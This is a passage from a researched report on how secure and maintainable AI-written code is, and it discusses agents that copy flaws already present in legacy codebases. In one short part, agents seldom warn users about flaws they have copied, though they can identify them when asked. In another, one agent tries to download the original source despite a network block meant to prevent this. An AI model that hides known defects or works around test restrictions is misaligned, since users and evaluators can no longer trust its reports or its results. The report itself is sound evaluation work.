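| Flawed programs, out of those that work | 25% | Vero and colleagues |
| Programs that work and have no known flaw, out of all programs | 60% | von Arx and colleagues |

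Most tests also use tasks where a security flaw is possible, such as a page that accepts text from the public, so their flaw rates are higher than the rate for all the code a programmer writes in a year.

### The first studies, in 2021 and 2022

Pearce and colleagues ran the first large test soon after Copilot's release. They wrote 89 unfinished programs that Copilot could complete either safely or unsafely, and asked for up to 25 versions of each. They checked the results with CodeQL, or by hand when CodeQL could not detect the flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In the three tasks designed to test for SQL injection, 33 of 57 programs had the flaw.

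The 40% figure, which became the best-known statistic in the field, comes from tasks where mistakes were likely. People often misread it as the share of all Copilot code that is insecure. But the researchers checked each program for only one kind of flaw, so some programs they counted as safe probably had other flaws. They did not check whether the programs worked.

Users decide whether to accept Copilot's suggestions, so researchers next studied people. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reported results for 47 people, mostly students. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, the OpenAI model family behind Copilot, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could use the internet and had up to two hours for the tasks, five of which the researchers analysed.

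People with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. In the database task, about 12 of the 33 people with the assistant (36%) wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without it (7%). The assistant tended to join the user's text to the command, as in the unsafe benefit lookup. In a task on digital signatures, it often chose libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure.

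People with the assistant were also more confident that their code was secure. Those who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who did not. Testing whether the code ran did not correct this confidence. One participant wrote tests, saw the code pass them and submitted an insecure answer.

The study was small, and its overall result is less certain than its fame suggests. After adjusting for security training, student status and programming experience, the researchers got a p-value of 0.056 across all the tasks. If the assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 18, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of one in 20.

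*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a study of 44 professional developers, each of whom worked both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code but gave only limited help in using security functions properly. Although the researchers had told them that security would count, few developers raised it with Copilot. Many did not realise their finished code was insecure, which suggests that professional experience does not prevent misplaced confidence.

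### Results from 2025 and 2026

Vero and colleagues tested whole programs rather than single functions. In their benchmark, BaxBench, a model writes the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server and handles requests. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 sets of web-building tools in six languages. The researchers tested 11 models, attacked every program that worked, and broke into about half of each model's working programs. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote a program that was both working and secure 35% of the time.

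By late 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had reached 60% on the same applications, though the comparison is not exact because von Arx and colleagues left out tests for one kind of flaw, judging those tests unreliable. They also built AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications ranging from easy to hard. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's programs for these applications worked 83% of the time but were both working and secure only 36% of the time, and only 25% of the time on the ten hardest.

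Coding agents have the same problem when they change existing projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) summarises two tests based on real codebases. In one, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request hinted at the flaw to avoid. In the other, the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure.

Veracode, which sells security-testing tools, has repeatedly given models 80 coding tasks that can be completed securely or insecurely. In 2025 it tested more than 100 models, and they produced insecure code 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 68% of the security tests, and six of the others passed between 50% and 53%. The average pass rate across all the models Veracode has tested is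 56%. The company profits from worry about insecure code, but its results are in line with those of the academic studies.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 Python tasks and scanned their first drafts with two static analysis tools. The tools found no problems in 54% of the drafts from Opus 4.8, 47% from Sonnet 4.6, 35% from the newer Sonnet 5 and 31% from Haiku 4.5. Nobody tried to attack the flagged code, so some of it may have been harmless.

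Surikov also cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files attributed to AI in public GitHub projects, which found at least one detectable flaw in 12.1% of files. It is unclear from Surikov's wording whether that figure covers all the files or only those in Python, which had the highest rate. Either way, it is far below Veracode's 44%. One likely reason is that many ordinary files do nothing an attacker could exploit. An agency's public claim form is more like Veracode's test tasks than like the average GitHub file.

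### Are the rates falling?

The best evidence that AI models are getting better at writing secure code comes from Santos de Moura and colleagues, who gave successive models from the same developers the same 119 tasks, 100 times each. Each task came with one test of whether the code worked and another that attacked it. The share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Every developer's newest main model wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than its first did.

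Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that worked but were insecure 28% of the time, barely less than the 31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro two years earlier. But more of the newer model's programs worked (94%, up from 69%), so the insecure share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%.

Newer models can also be worse at avoiding particular flaws. The latest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek more often write code that lets an attacker tie up the computer with a specially written search request. Earlier models used a simpler search that did not have this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 kinds of flaw the researchers studied most closely. They recommend repeating security checks after every change of model, and an agency that pays a supplier to write code should expect the supplier to do the same.

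Veracode's average has barely risen, from 55% to 56%. It covers many models, including weak ones, so a strong new release changes it little. But the best score has not risen either. Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that GPT-5 models that reason before answering passed at least 70% of Veracode's tests, slightly more than GPT-5.5 did later. Different tasks may explain part of the disagreement between Veracode and Santos de Moura and colleagues, since only Veracode includes Java, the language in which models do worst.

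Their tasks had also been public before most of the models came out, so some models may have seen them in training, which would exaggerate the improvement. The flaw rate for the best models has still probably fallen substantially since 2024, but it remains too high to release their code without checking it. Even with a lower rate, the total number of flaws could rise. For example, it would grow by 50% if the rate halved while the amount of AI-written code tripled.

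### How AI compares with human programmers

People write insecure code too. In Perry and colleagues' study, only 21% of participants without an assistant wrote a secure answer to the signature task, and 29% did so on a task about restricting access to files. The study is the fairest comparison here because it assigned the assistant at random. However, only 14 people worked without the assistant, and the AI model is now several generations old.

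In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022), Asare and colleagues took places where human programmers had introduced a flaw into C or C++ code, removed the code and asked Copilot to fill the gap. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than it wrote the later fix, though not every time. This does not show that Copilot is safer than human programmers, because the researchers chose only cases where humans had made the mistake. For the same reason, the study does not measure how often either would introduce a flaw in ordinary work.

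None of the recent tests had professional programmers do the same tasks under the same conditions. We therefore know that current models often write insecure code, but not whether they do so more often than the programmers a benefit agency would otherwise employ.

### Little of this evidence covers mainframe code

These tests mostly use modern languages for websites and other new software. BaxBench uses Go, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. The CWEval tasks that Santos de Moura and colleagues used are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Neither includes COBOL, so the results apply most directly to the web pages in front of an old system, such as those New Jersey rebuilt in 2020.

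SQL injection is also more likely there than in COBOL, where programs usually contain fixed database commands and pass in the claim number as data, much like the safe version of the benefit lookup. A COBOL program that builds its commands while running can still have the flaw.

AI may well do worse in COBOL than in Python. In BaxBench, models produced fewer working programs with less popular languages and tools, and a larger share of the working programs were insecure. Much of the world's COBOL is private, so models have had less of it to learn from. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that 27 of their 32 models had their highest flaw rate in C, partly because C programmers often have to write protections that Python provides ready-made.

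A mainframe's security also depends on settings outside the program, such as who may start a batch run or read the file it produces. An AI tool given only the COBOL cannot check these settings, and neither can a test that runs one function at a time.

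## How coding agents copy flaws already in the code

In BaxBench and most similar tests, a model writes a program from scratch, which maintainers seldom do. An agent that changes a forty-year-old benefit system first reads the existing code, and its new code tends to resemble the old. If the old code has an unfixed security flaw, as seven of the 11 federal systems on GAO's list do, the agent may copy the flaw.

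Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes how the company's coding agent explores code by moving through folders, opening files, searching for names and following references between files. Suppose a programmer at a benefits agency asks it for a page where people on a new benefit can look up their payments. The agent will probably find the lookup page for an existing benefit and model the new one on it. The agency usually wants this, because the two pages will then handle errors and connect to the database in the same way. But if the old page is open to SQL injection, the new one may be too.

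Language models copied flaws in existing code before anyone built agents. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to the training data, in which buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. In tests of OpenAI's Codex from 2021, larger models wrote more correct code overall, but their performance dropped more than that of smaller models when the code they had to continue contained subtle bugs. Better models would therefore not necessarily stop copying flaws.

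### The ETH Zurich experiments

In November 2026, four researchers at ETH Zurich published the first experiments on whether agents do the same, in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They gave an agent the same task in several copies of a project that differed only in the security of the related code. That code guarded against a certain kind of flaw in the secure context and had the flaw in the insecure context. Some tasks also had an empty context, with no related code.

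The researchers scored each context by the share of all implementations that both worked and withstood the attacks, as von Arx and colleagues did. The difference between an agent's scores in the secure and insecure contexts shows how much the existing code influenced it.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked coding agents to write 24 web applications from AutoBaxBench in each of Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, for 96 tasks in total. The project folder already held up to five finished applications, which the researchers call neighbours. The new application did not depend on its neighbours, and the request did not mention them. The researchers wrote a patch for each flaw in each neighbour, so they could make the neighbour secure or insecure without changing what it did. Each agent attempted every task three times.

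| Agent | Change with insecure neighbours | Change with secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai, China) | −4.5 points | +1.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The changes are relative to the empty context. The gain for Opus 5 and the fall for GPT-5.6 Sol are calculated from the published averages and gaps. A fall of 3.4 points is small, about ten more failures in 288 attempts. Still, code unrelated to the task had an effect, and for two of the three agents, good neighbouring code helped more than bad neighbouring code hurt.

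The second experiment used real code from five widely used C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. The researchers removed code from places where a programmer had made a memory error and later fixed it, then asked the agent to fill the gap. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure and one where it was mostly insecure. Each agent tried each version five times. An implementation passed if the project compiled and the input that had triggered the original error no longer triggered it.

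All five agents tested, including the newest two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse in the insecure version. Their scores were 25 to 49 points lower, with an average gap of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, passing 91 times out of 100 in the secure version and 42 in the insecure one.

One of the tasks comes from OpenSC, which is software for smart cards. The missing code had to add a two-byte file number to the end of a path. In simplified form:

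```c
if (path_len >= MAX_LEN - 2) return ERROR;   /* absent in the insecure version */
path[path_len++] = id / 256;
path[path_len++] = id % 256;
```

The path is stored in a fixed amount of memory, and the first line rejects any path that leaves no room for two more bytes. Without that check, an overlong path makes the program write into whatever memory comes next, which can crash it or give an attacker a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol found the same logic in the code for another brand of card. In the insecure version, that code lacked the check, and the program crashed on the researchers' test input after the agent copied it. In the secure version, the agent said it was applying the block "verbatim", including the check, and the program survived. The agent copied the existing code both times, so the safety of the result depended on whether that code had the check.

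The researchers suggest that the effect was much larger in C and C++ because an agent filling a gap in a real project has to read the surrounding code, whereas it can ignore a neighbouring web application. The design of the test also matters, because the C and C++ tasks had no empty context for comparison. The missing code makes no sense without the project around it. The 35.4 points therefore combine the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones, and the two cannot be separated.

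Agents also copied the specific kinds of flaw present in neighbouring applications. When those applications had only kinds of flaw that could not occur in the new application, its security barely changed. A neighbouring application that stores passwords badly makes the new one more likely to do the same, but has little effect on the rest of its security.

### What instructions changed

The researchers repeated the tests with a sentence or two added to the request. One addition, which told the agent to explore the existing code and follow its structure and style, made agents copy both secure and insecure code more. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled to 9 points, and the gaps in the C and C++ projects widened to between 39 and 55 points.

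A second added instruction told the agent to be careful with existing code and not to copy its bugs. When the neighbouring code was insecure, this instruction returned Opus 5 to the score it had with no neighbouring code, helped GLM 5.3 a little and did not change GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Secure neighbouring code helped less with this instruction than with the one to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, good and bad, whereas an agency wants them to tell the two apart.

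The third was a general reminder to follow good security practice, which substantially improved the web applications. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the C and C++ tasks every time in the secure version but only 68% of the time in the insecure one. Across the five agents, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained after either the warning or the reminder.

Correcting an agent once does little to prevent the same kind of mistake in later sessions either. In *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026), three agents fixed 86% of the security flaws in their code after seeing the test it had failed. In a new session, on a task with the same kind of flaw, they repeated the mistake 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the first flaw. None of the agents had saved a note about the fix. When the researchers asked for notes, nearly half covered only the particular functions or fields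 the agents had just repaired, and the notes helped mainly with variants of the same task. All three agents ran on one model, Qwen3.6, so stronger models may retain more. But an agent that starts each session without the lesson will look to the code for guidance, and the code may still contain the old mistake.

### Agents can often find the flaw they have just copied

For the C and C++ implementations that had reproduced the original error, the Zurich team then continued the conversation, separately asking the agent whether its code contained any bugs and why it had written the code that way. They also checked whether the agent had warned the user when it first handed over the work.

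| Agent | Found the flaw when asked to review | Said it had followed similar flawed code | Had warned the user unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| Average of the three | 69.9% | 76.5% | 3.9% |

An agent had to identify the specific flaw to be credited with finding it, so vague warnings did not count. The first two columns are based on at most 60 implementations per agent, too few to rank the three agents. The team checked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only for warnings. Claude Opus 5 gave them in 5.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 0%.

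The second column is weaker evidence than the first, because a model's explanation of its own work is also generated text and may not describe what produced the code. Here, though, the explanations agree with the experiment, in which changing the other code changed the result.

Other researchers have found the same gap between what models can spot and what they write. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave older models 89 pieces of their own code, each with a flaw the researchers had proved mathematically, and the models identified 70 of the flaws. *SecReason* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning mentioned security while it was writing a program, the program still failed security tests in 5.4% to 61.1% of cases.

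Neither of the two review experiments asked agents to review sound code, so neither measured false alarms, which matter to an agency whose staff have to read the reports. Anthropic warns in its *best practices* for its agent that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. The Zurich researchers also did not test how often an agent that finds its flaw then repairs it properly.

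### How far this carries to a benefit system

Nobody has run this experiment on COBOL or on government code. The 20 pairs come from only five projects, and the researchers picked them because copying could happen there. They started with 1,507 known memory errors and kept the 804 that were fixed by changing a single function, then the 253 of those with similar code elsewhere in the project. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and used 20. The 35-point gap therefore applies to places where a mistake is easy to make and there is a tempting example nearby to copy, and it doesn't estimate how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary maintenance.

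COBOL programmers rarely manage memory by hand, so errors like the one in OpenSC are less typical in COBOL, though a program can still run past the end of a table if the compiler's range checks are off. The web applications are more like the claim forms and certification pages in front of a mainframe, and the effect in those applications was only a few points.

Some features of an old system could make copying more likely. The C and C++ projects tested are public, so the models may have seen the corrected code in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the original source in half its attempts, but failed because the researchers had cut off the network. A state's benefit code is mostly private, so a model has not seen a corrected version. Old business systems also tend to be full of near-identical programs, which gives an agent more to imitate. In the web experiment, five neighbours had a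 stronger effect than one.

Agents might copy business rules in the same way. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested four models on adapting existing code to a new setting and found that they often missed bugs that the new setting created. An agent building Pandemic Unemployment Assistance from the ordinary unemployment program could have carried over the check on wages reported by an employer. That check is correct in the ordinary program but wrong for a self-employed hairdresser, and a security scan would not flag it.

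The Zurich researchers warn that each copied flaw becomes another example to copy, and that codebases may steadily get worse. They tested one step, so the rest is a forecast. A rough calculation from GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggests that the damage would level off. The agent failed 9% of the time among secure examples and 58% among insecure ones. Suppose every failure is a flaw, and the risk rises evenly with the share *s* of similar passages that are flawed:

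chance that the next passage is flawed = 0.09 + 0.49 × *s*

The flawed share of the code stops changing when it equals the chance that a new passage is flawed, at 0.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 18%. Code that starts clean would drift up to that share, twice what it would be without copying. If half the code starts out flawed, about a third of new passages would be flawed at first, so the flawed share would fall slowly while the number of flaws kept growing. Real code will not follow the formula closely, but starting with flawed code clearly leads to more flaws.

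### Cleaning the code first and reviewing separately

The researchers advise developers to fix existing vulnerabilities before giving agents new work. Agents mostly copied flaws from similar code, and mostly reproduced the same kind of flaw, so an agency adding a payment page could start by fixing its existing payment pages and leave the rest for later. Fixing everything first sounds hopeless in a system of several million lines, and agencies have reasons to leave old faults alone, as Florida did when it feared that a repair would break claims processing. An agency that uses AI for the repairs also has to check them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that AI-written patches often closed only some of the routes to a flaw.

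General tidying is no substitute for fixing the flaws that agents copy. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi (2026) ran Claude Code 660 times on matched tidy and messy versions of the same projects. It completed the tasks equally often in both. In the tidy versions it reread files 34% less often and processed 7 to 8% less text, which saves money. Trivedi works for Sonar, which sells tools for keeping code tidy, so the finding on task completion goes against the company's interest.

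Anthropic also advises users to point its agent to patterns worth following. The gains from secure neighbouring code suggest that it would help to name in the request a few programs vetted by a security specialist. An agency can also write rules for the agent to read every time, but they need to be specific. Guo and colleagues found that neither a one-line security reminder nor a standard list of 218 secure coding principles made a measurable difference to repeated flaws, while restating the relevant principle for the kind of code being written cut them from 27.5% to 16.7%. For a benefit system, such a rule might be that any page showing a claim must first check that the person asking is the claimant or a member of staff assigned to the claim.

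The researchers also suggest a review after the agent finishes, since agents found about 70% of their copied flaws when asked. The researchers asked in the same conversation that had produced the code. Anthropic recommends using a fresh session that sees only the change and the criteria, so that the reasoning behind the code does not influence the review. Nobody has compared how well the two approaches catch copied flaws. A fresh reviewer could also repeat the original mistake if it judges the new page by how well it matches the old one.

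## How code quality changes as agents keep extending it

The Zurich experiments tested one change at a time, but a benefit system goes through thousands, each made to the code that earlier changes left. The code can pass its tests after every change and still get harder to modify, which is how a new system gradually becomes a legacy system.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a state's benefits software has a function (a named block of code that does one job) that calculates the weekly benefit. The legislature adds a supplement for claimants with children, and the quickest way to program it is to put an extra "if" in that function. A year later seasonal workers get different rules, so another "if" is added. Each change is small and correct, but after twenty of them the function has so many possible paths that nobody can safely change one rule without checking how it interacts with the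 others.

Agents also duplicate code, which causes the same trouble as a programmer's hurried copy of the benefit formula. Early design choices can create even more work. If the first version of a system stores one address per claimant and a later law requires separate home and postal addresses, every screen, letter and batch run that uses the address has to change.

Tests seldom detect damage to code's structure. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark in which agents patch code repeatedly, three strong models' code sometimes scored lower as they kept patching it. In 85% to 98% of those cases, the code still ran correctly and only its structure had worsened.

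### Measuring erosion

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, devised a score for the habit of patching new logic into functions that are already complicated. They call it erosion. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. Every function then gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

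erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The square root limits the effect of length, so a function four times as long has only twice the mass. A score of 0 means that no function has a complexity above 10.

Take a hypothetical program with one large function and nine small ones, to which an agent has to add ten branches.

| Version of the program | Mass of the large function | Mass of the small functions | Erosion |
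|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 × √100 = 200 | 9 × 4 × √25 = 180 | 200 ÷ 380 = 53% |
| Ten branches added to the large function | 30 × √144 = 360 | 180 | 360 ÷ 540 = 67% |
| Ten branches put in two new functions | 200 | 180 + 2 × 6 × √25 = 240 | 200 ÷ 440 = 45% |

The last two versions could do the same thing and pass the same tests. The researchers also score verbosity, the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines in the program.

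### What 15 agents did to their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, so the agent decides how to organise the code it will later have to extend. SlopCodeBench scores each checkpoint with tests the agent never sees, including all tests from earlier checkpoints, which show whether a change has broken something that used to work.

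In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to handle Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built Python-specific rules into every part of the first version has a lot to rewrite.

The researchers tested 15 models in Python, and none passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. That standard is strict because a mistake at the second checkpoint can make every later one fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the new tests counted, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 67.3% when only tests of core features counted.

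Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with a standard Python tool. By the last checkpoint, the agent had replaced it with handwritten code that had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

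The agents also did worse as they went on. Their pass rate on core features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. The researchers' check gives little evidence that erosion caused the decline, because the correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.02. The number of lines of code had a stronger correlation with that pass rate, at −0.21, and predicted the next checkpoint's cost much better than erosion did. The pass rate may have fallen simply because later checkpoints are harder.

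Erosion therefore describes a program's structure but does not predict its next failure, at least over three to eight changes. Complicated functions may matter much more after three hundred changes, but nobody has run an experiment that long.

### How human projects compare

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects written mainly by people, ranging from hobby projects to well-known frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each project's history.

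| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The difference in the averages is large and probably real. The growth rates are harder to compare because a step for an agent is a major new feature in a small program, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled commits, often in a large, mature codebase. Human projects also get more verbose almost as often as the agents' programs do, but much more slowly.

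Erosion was higher after January 2024 in 59% of the 321 projects with enough commits before and after that date. The typical rise was only 0.014, less than the rise in an agent's program over one checkpoint. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but the comparison can't show that they caused the rise.

### Better prompts and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three models. One listed habits to avoid, such as deep nesting and functions that do everything. It cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex. The code started cleaner but generally still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4's code improved. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%. The other prompt told the agent to plan before coding and reduced erosion less. The two prompts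 raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12% on average.

The effect of a prompt may also depend on the system. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) compared two software architectures under four sets of instructions and concluded that the architecture determined how much the wording of the instructions changed the structure of the code. An agency could not assume that a style instruction that worked on its website would work on its payment system.

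Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark, publishes scores for models released since. The figures below come from its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in November 2026, when it did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
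| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | $7.91 |
| GLM 5.3 | Extra high | 12.2% | 0.56 | $1.86 |

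The best strict score has risen by only 1.5 points since GPT-5.5, and every model in the table still has more erosion than the average human project. Newer models have improved in other ways. Claude Opus 5.5 passes the core tests at 74% of checkpoints, and GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at the extra-high setting is 0.16, below the human average of 0.19. (Snorkel AI now lists more wasteful patterns than the original paper did, so the two verbosity figures may not be strictly comparable.)

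For both models with two effort settings in the table, the higher setting produced less erosion but cost roughly three to four times as much. An agency that chose the cheaper setting would not notice the extra erosion from checkpoint results, since Opus 5.5 passed slightly more checkpoints on medium effort.

### What happens to AI's changes in real projects

SlopCodeBench programs are small and nobody uses them. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed AI-written code in 6,299 public GitHub projects. They collected 302,600 commits that carried the signature of one of five assistants: Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. They ran static analysis tools on each changed file before and after the commit, and attributed a new problem to the commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the problem was still in the latest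 version of the project.

One study found 484,366 problems, all from about 9% of the commits it examined. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it, 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security problems. The most common smell was code that catches every kind of error at once, which can hide real faults. In a benefit system, for example, an overnight job written this way might skip a claim with a malformed date without reporting the error.

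By the time of the study, 22.7% of the problems were still there. The proportion did not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for problems less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% for older ones. Developers may fix most problems soon after they appear and then leave the rest, although the older problems also come from earlier tools and different projects. The figures are approximate. When two of the researchers checked 99 problems by hand, 86% were genuine, and the survival check was right about 85% of the time. A problem also counted as gone if someone deleted the file.

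Liu and colleagues decided against building a human baseline because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a group of supposedly human commits would contain AI code too. The study therefore can't show whether 22.7% is high, and the researchers cite earlier work in which smells in human-written code also lasted a long time.

An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), did have a comparison group. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The researchers identified the adopters by the settings file Cursor leaves in a project. They used data from the projects without Cursor, and from the adopters' own months before adoption, to predict how each adopter would have developed without it, then subtracted the prediction from what happened.

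In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as much code as expected, but this gain was gone after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. The researchers controlled for the size of the codebase, so code growth doesn't fully explain the added complexity. Duplicated code rose by 7%, which is within the margin of error. A further analysis suggested that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later development.

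A team might adopt Cursor just as it begins a burst of ambitious work that would raise complexity anyway. The researchers matched projects on their previous six months of activity to reduce this problem, but they couldn't observe teams' plans. The typical adopter also had only three contributors and used tools from 2024 and 2025. The study is still the best evidence that adopting an agent makes real code more complex, and the newer SlopCodeBench scores give little reason to think the tendency has disappeared.

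Results elsewhere are more mixed. In the 24 studies that Gəruslu and colleagues reviewed, AI assistance sometimes improved maintainability and complexity and sometimes made them worse.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a study, now under way, that could supply the comparison Liu and colleagues lacked, but it reports no results yet. The researchers will take faults that people fixed before 2021, return each project to its state just before the repair, and ask agents to fix the same faults. They can then compare the two repairs for technical debt and track how the difference changes over successive releases. The projects are public, so the models may have seen some of the human repairs in training, which would tend to make the agents look better than they are.

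### Why shortcuts may be dearer in old systems

Technical debt works like a loan. The principal is the work of fixing the shortcut, and the interest is the extra effort that every later change takes until somebody fixes it. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* that AI-generated code often carries a much higher interest rate than other code, particularly in an old system. Such a system is already tangled, and new code that doesn't follow its conventions adds more connections that programmers must trace.

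A system's lifespan matters too. Suppose a shortcut saves two hours but adds 15 minutes to each later change in the same program. In a prototype that changes four times before being discarded, the shortcut adds one hour of later work, so it was worth taking. In a benefit program that changes once a month for thirty years, it adds 90 hours.

Anderson and colleagues base their argument on interviews with software staff, the trade press and an economic model in which performance rises briefly before technical debt overtakes it. They did not measure the same tool on old and new codebases. Part of their reasoning is also out of date, because an engineer's complaint that AI can't see what a codebase is like was fair for chat tools, but coding agents read the codebase before they write. Reading it doesn't remove the problem, though, since the Zurich experiments show that agents that read old code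 also copy its flaws.

They suggest that it may be best not to deploy AI-generated code at all where inexperienced developers are working on a legacy system, as is the case at public agencies whose veteran COBOL programmers have retired. In Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software*, Anderson adds that an organisation using AI on a legacy system has to set aside more time for removing technical debt.

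### Can cheap refactoring pay the debt down?

AI may also be able to reduce technical debt. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and organisations put it off because it takes skilled people a long time. If an agent can do it overnight, that reason for delay no longer applies. One developer interviewed by Anderson and colleagues expected AI to reduce technical debt rapidly, and the researchers think this is likely to become an important use of these tools.

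Agents already do a good deal of refactoring, but much of it is superficial. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 26.1% of the agent-made Java commits it examined explicitly aimed to refactor code. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) cites large studies by Horikawa and colleagues in which agents mostly made edits such as renaming variables and seldom reorganised the design.

Liu and colleagues found that the AI commits they studied removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a small net improvement. But the commits added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. If those rates held in a benefit system, its code would become slightly tidier but less secure.

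Trivedi had agents clean up three untidy codebases one warning at a time. The number of warnings fell by 72% to 88%, but complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5% to 9%, and the agents left a few of the largest functions alone. Properly breaking up a large function could reduce the amount of text agents had to process later. In one project, agents replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that called named helpers, and agents processed 35% less text on a later task. In another, they added helpers around the main logic but left that logic in place, and agents processed 8% more text on a later task.

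Giving an agent measurements of its code while it works has a much stronger effect than general advice in the prompt. For *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) built a tool that measures the functions an agent has just changed, lists those with a complexity above 6 and asks the agent to simplify them before continuing. A control group of agents received the same instructions just as often, but without the measurements.

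| Model | Erosion with reminders only | Erosion with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.002 |
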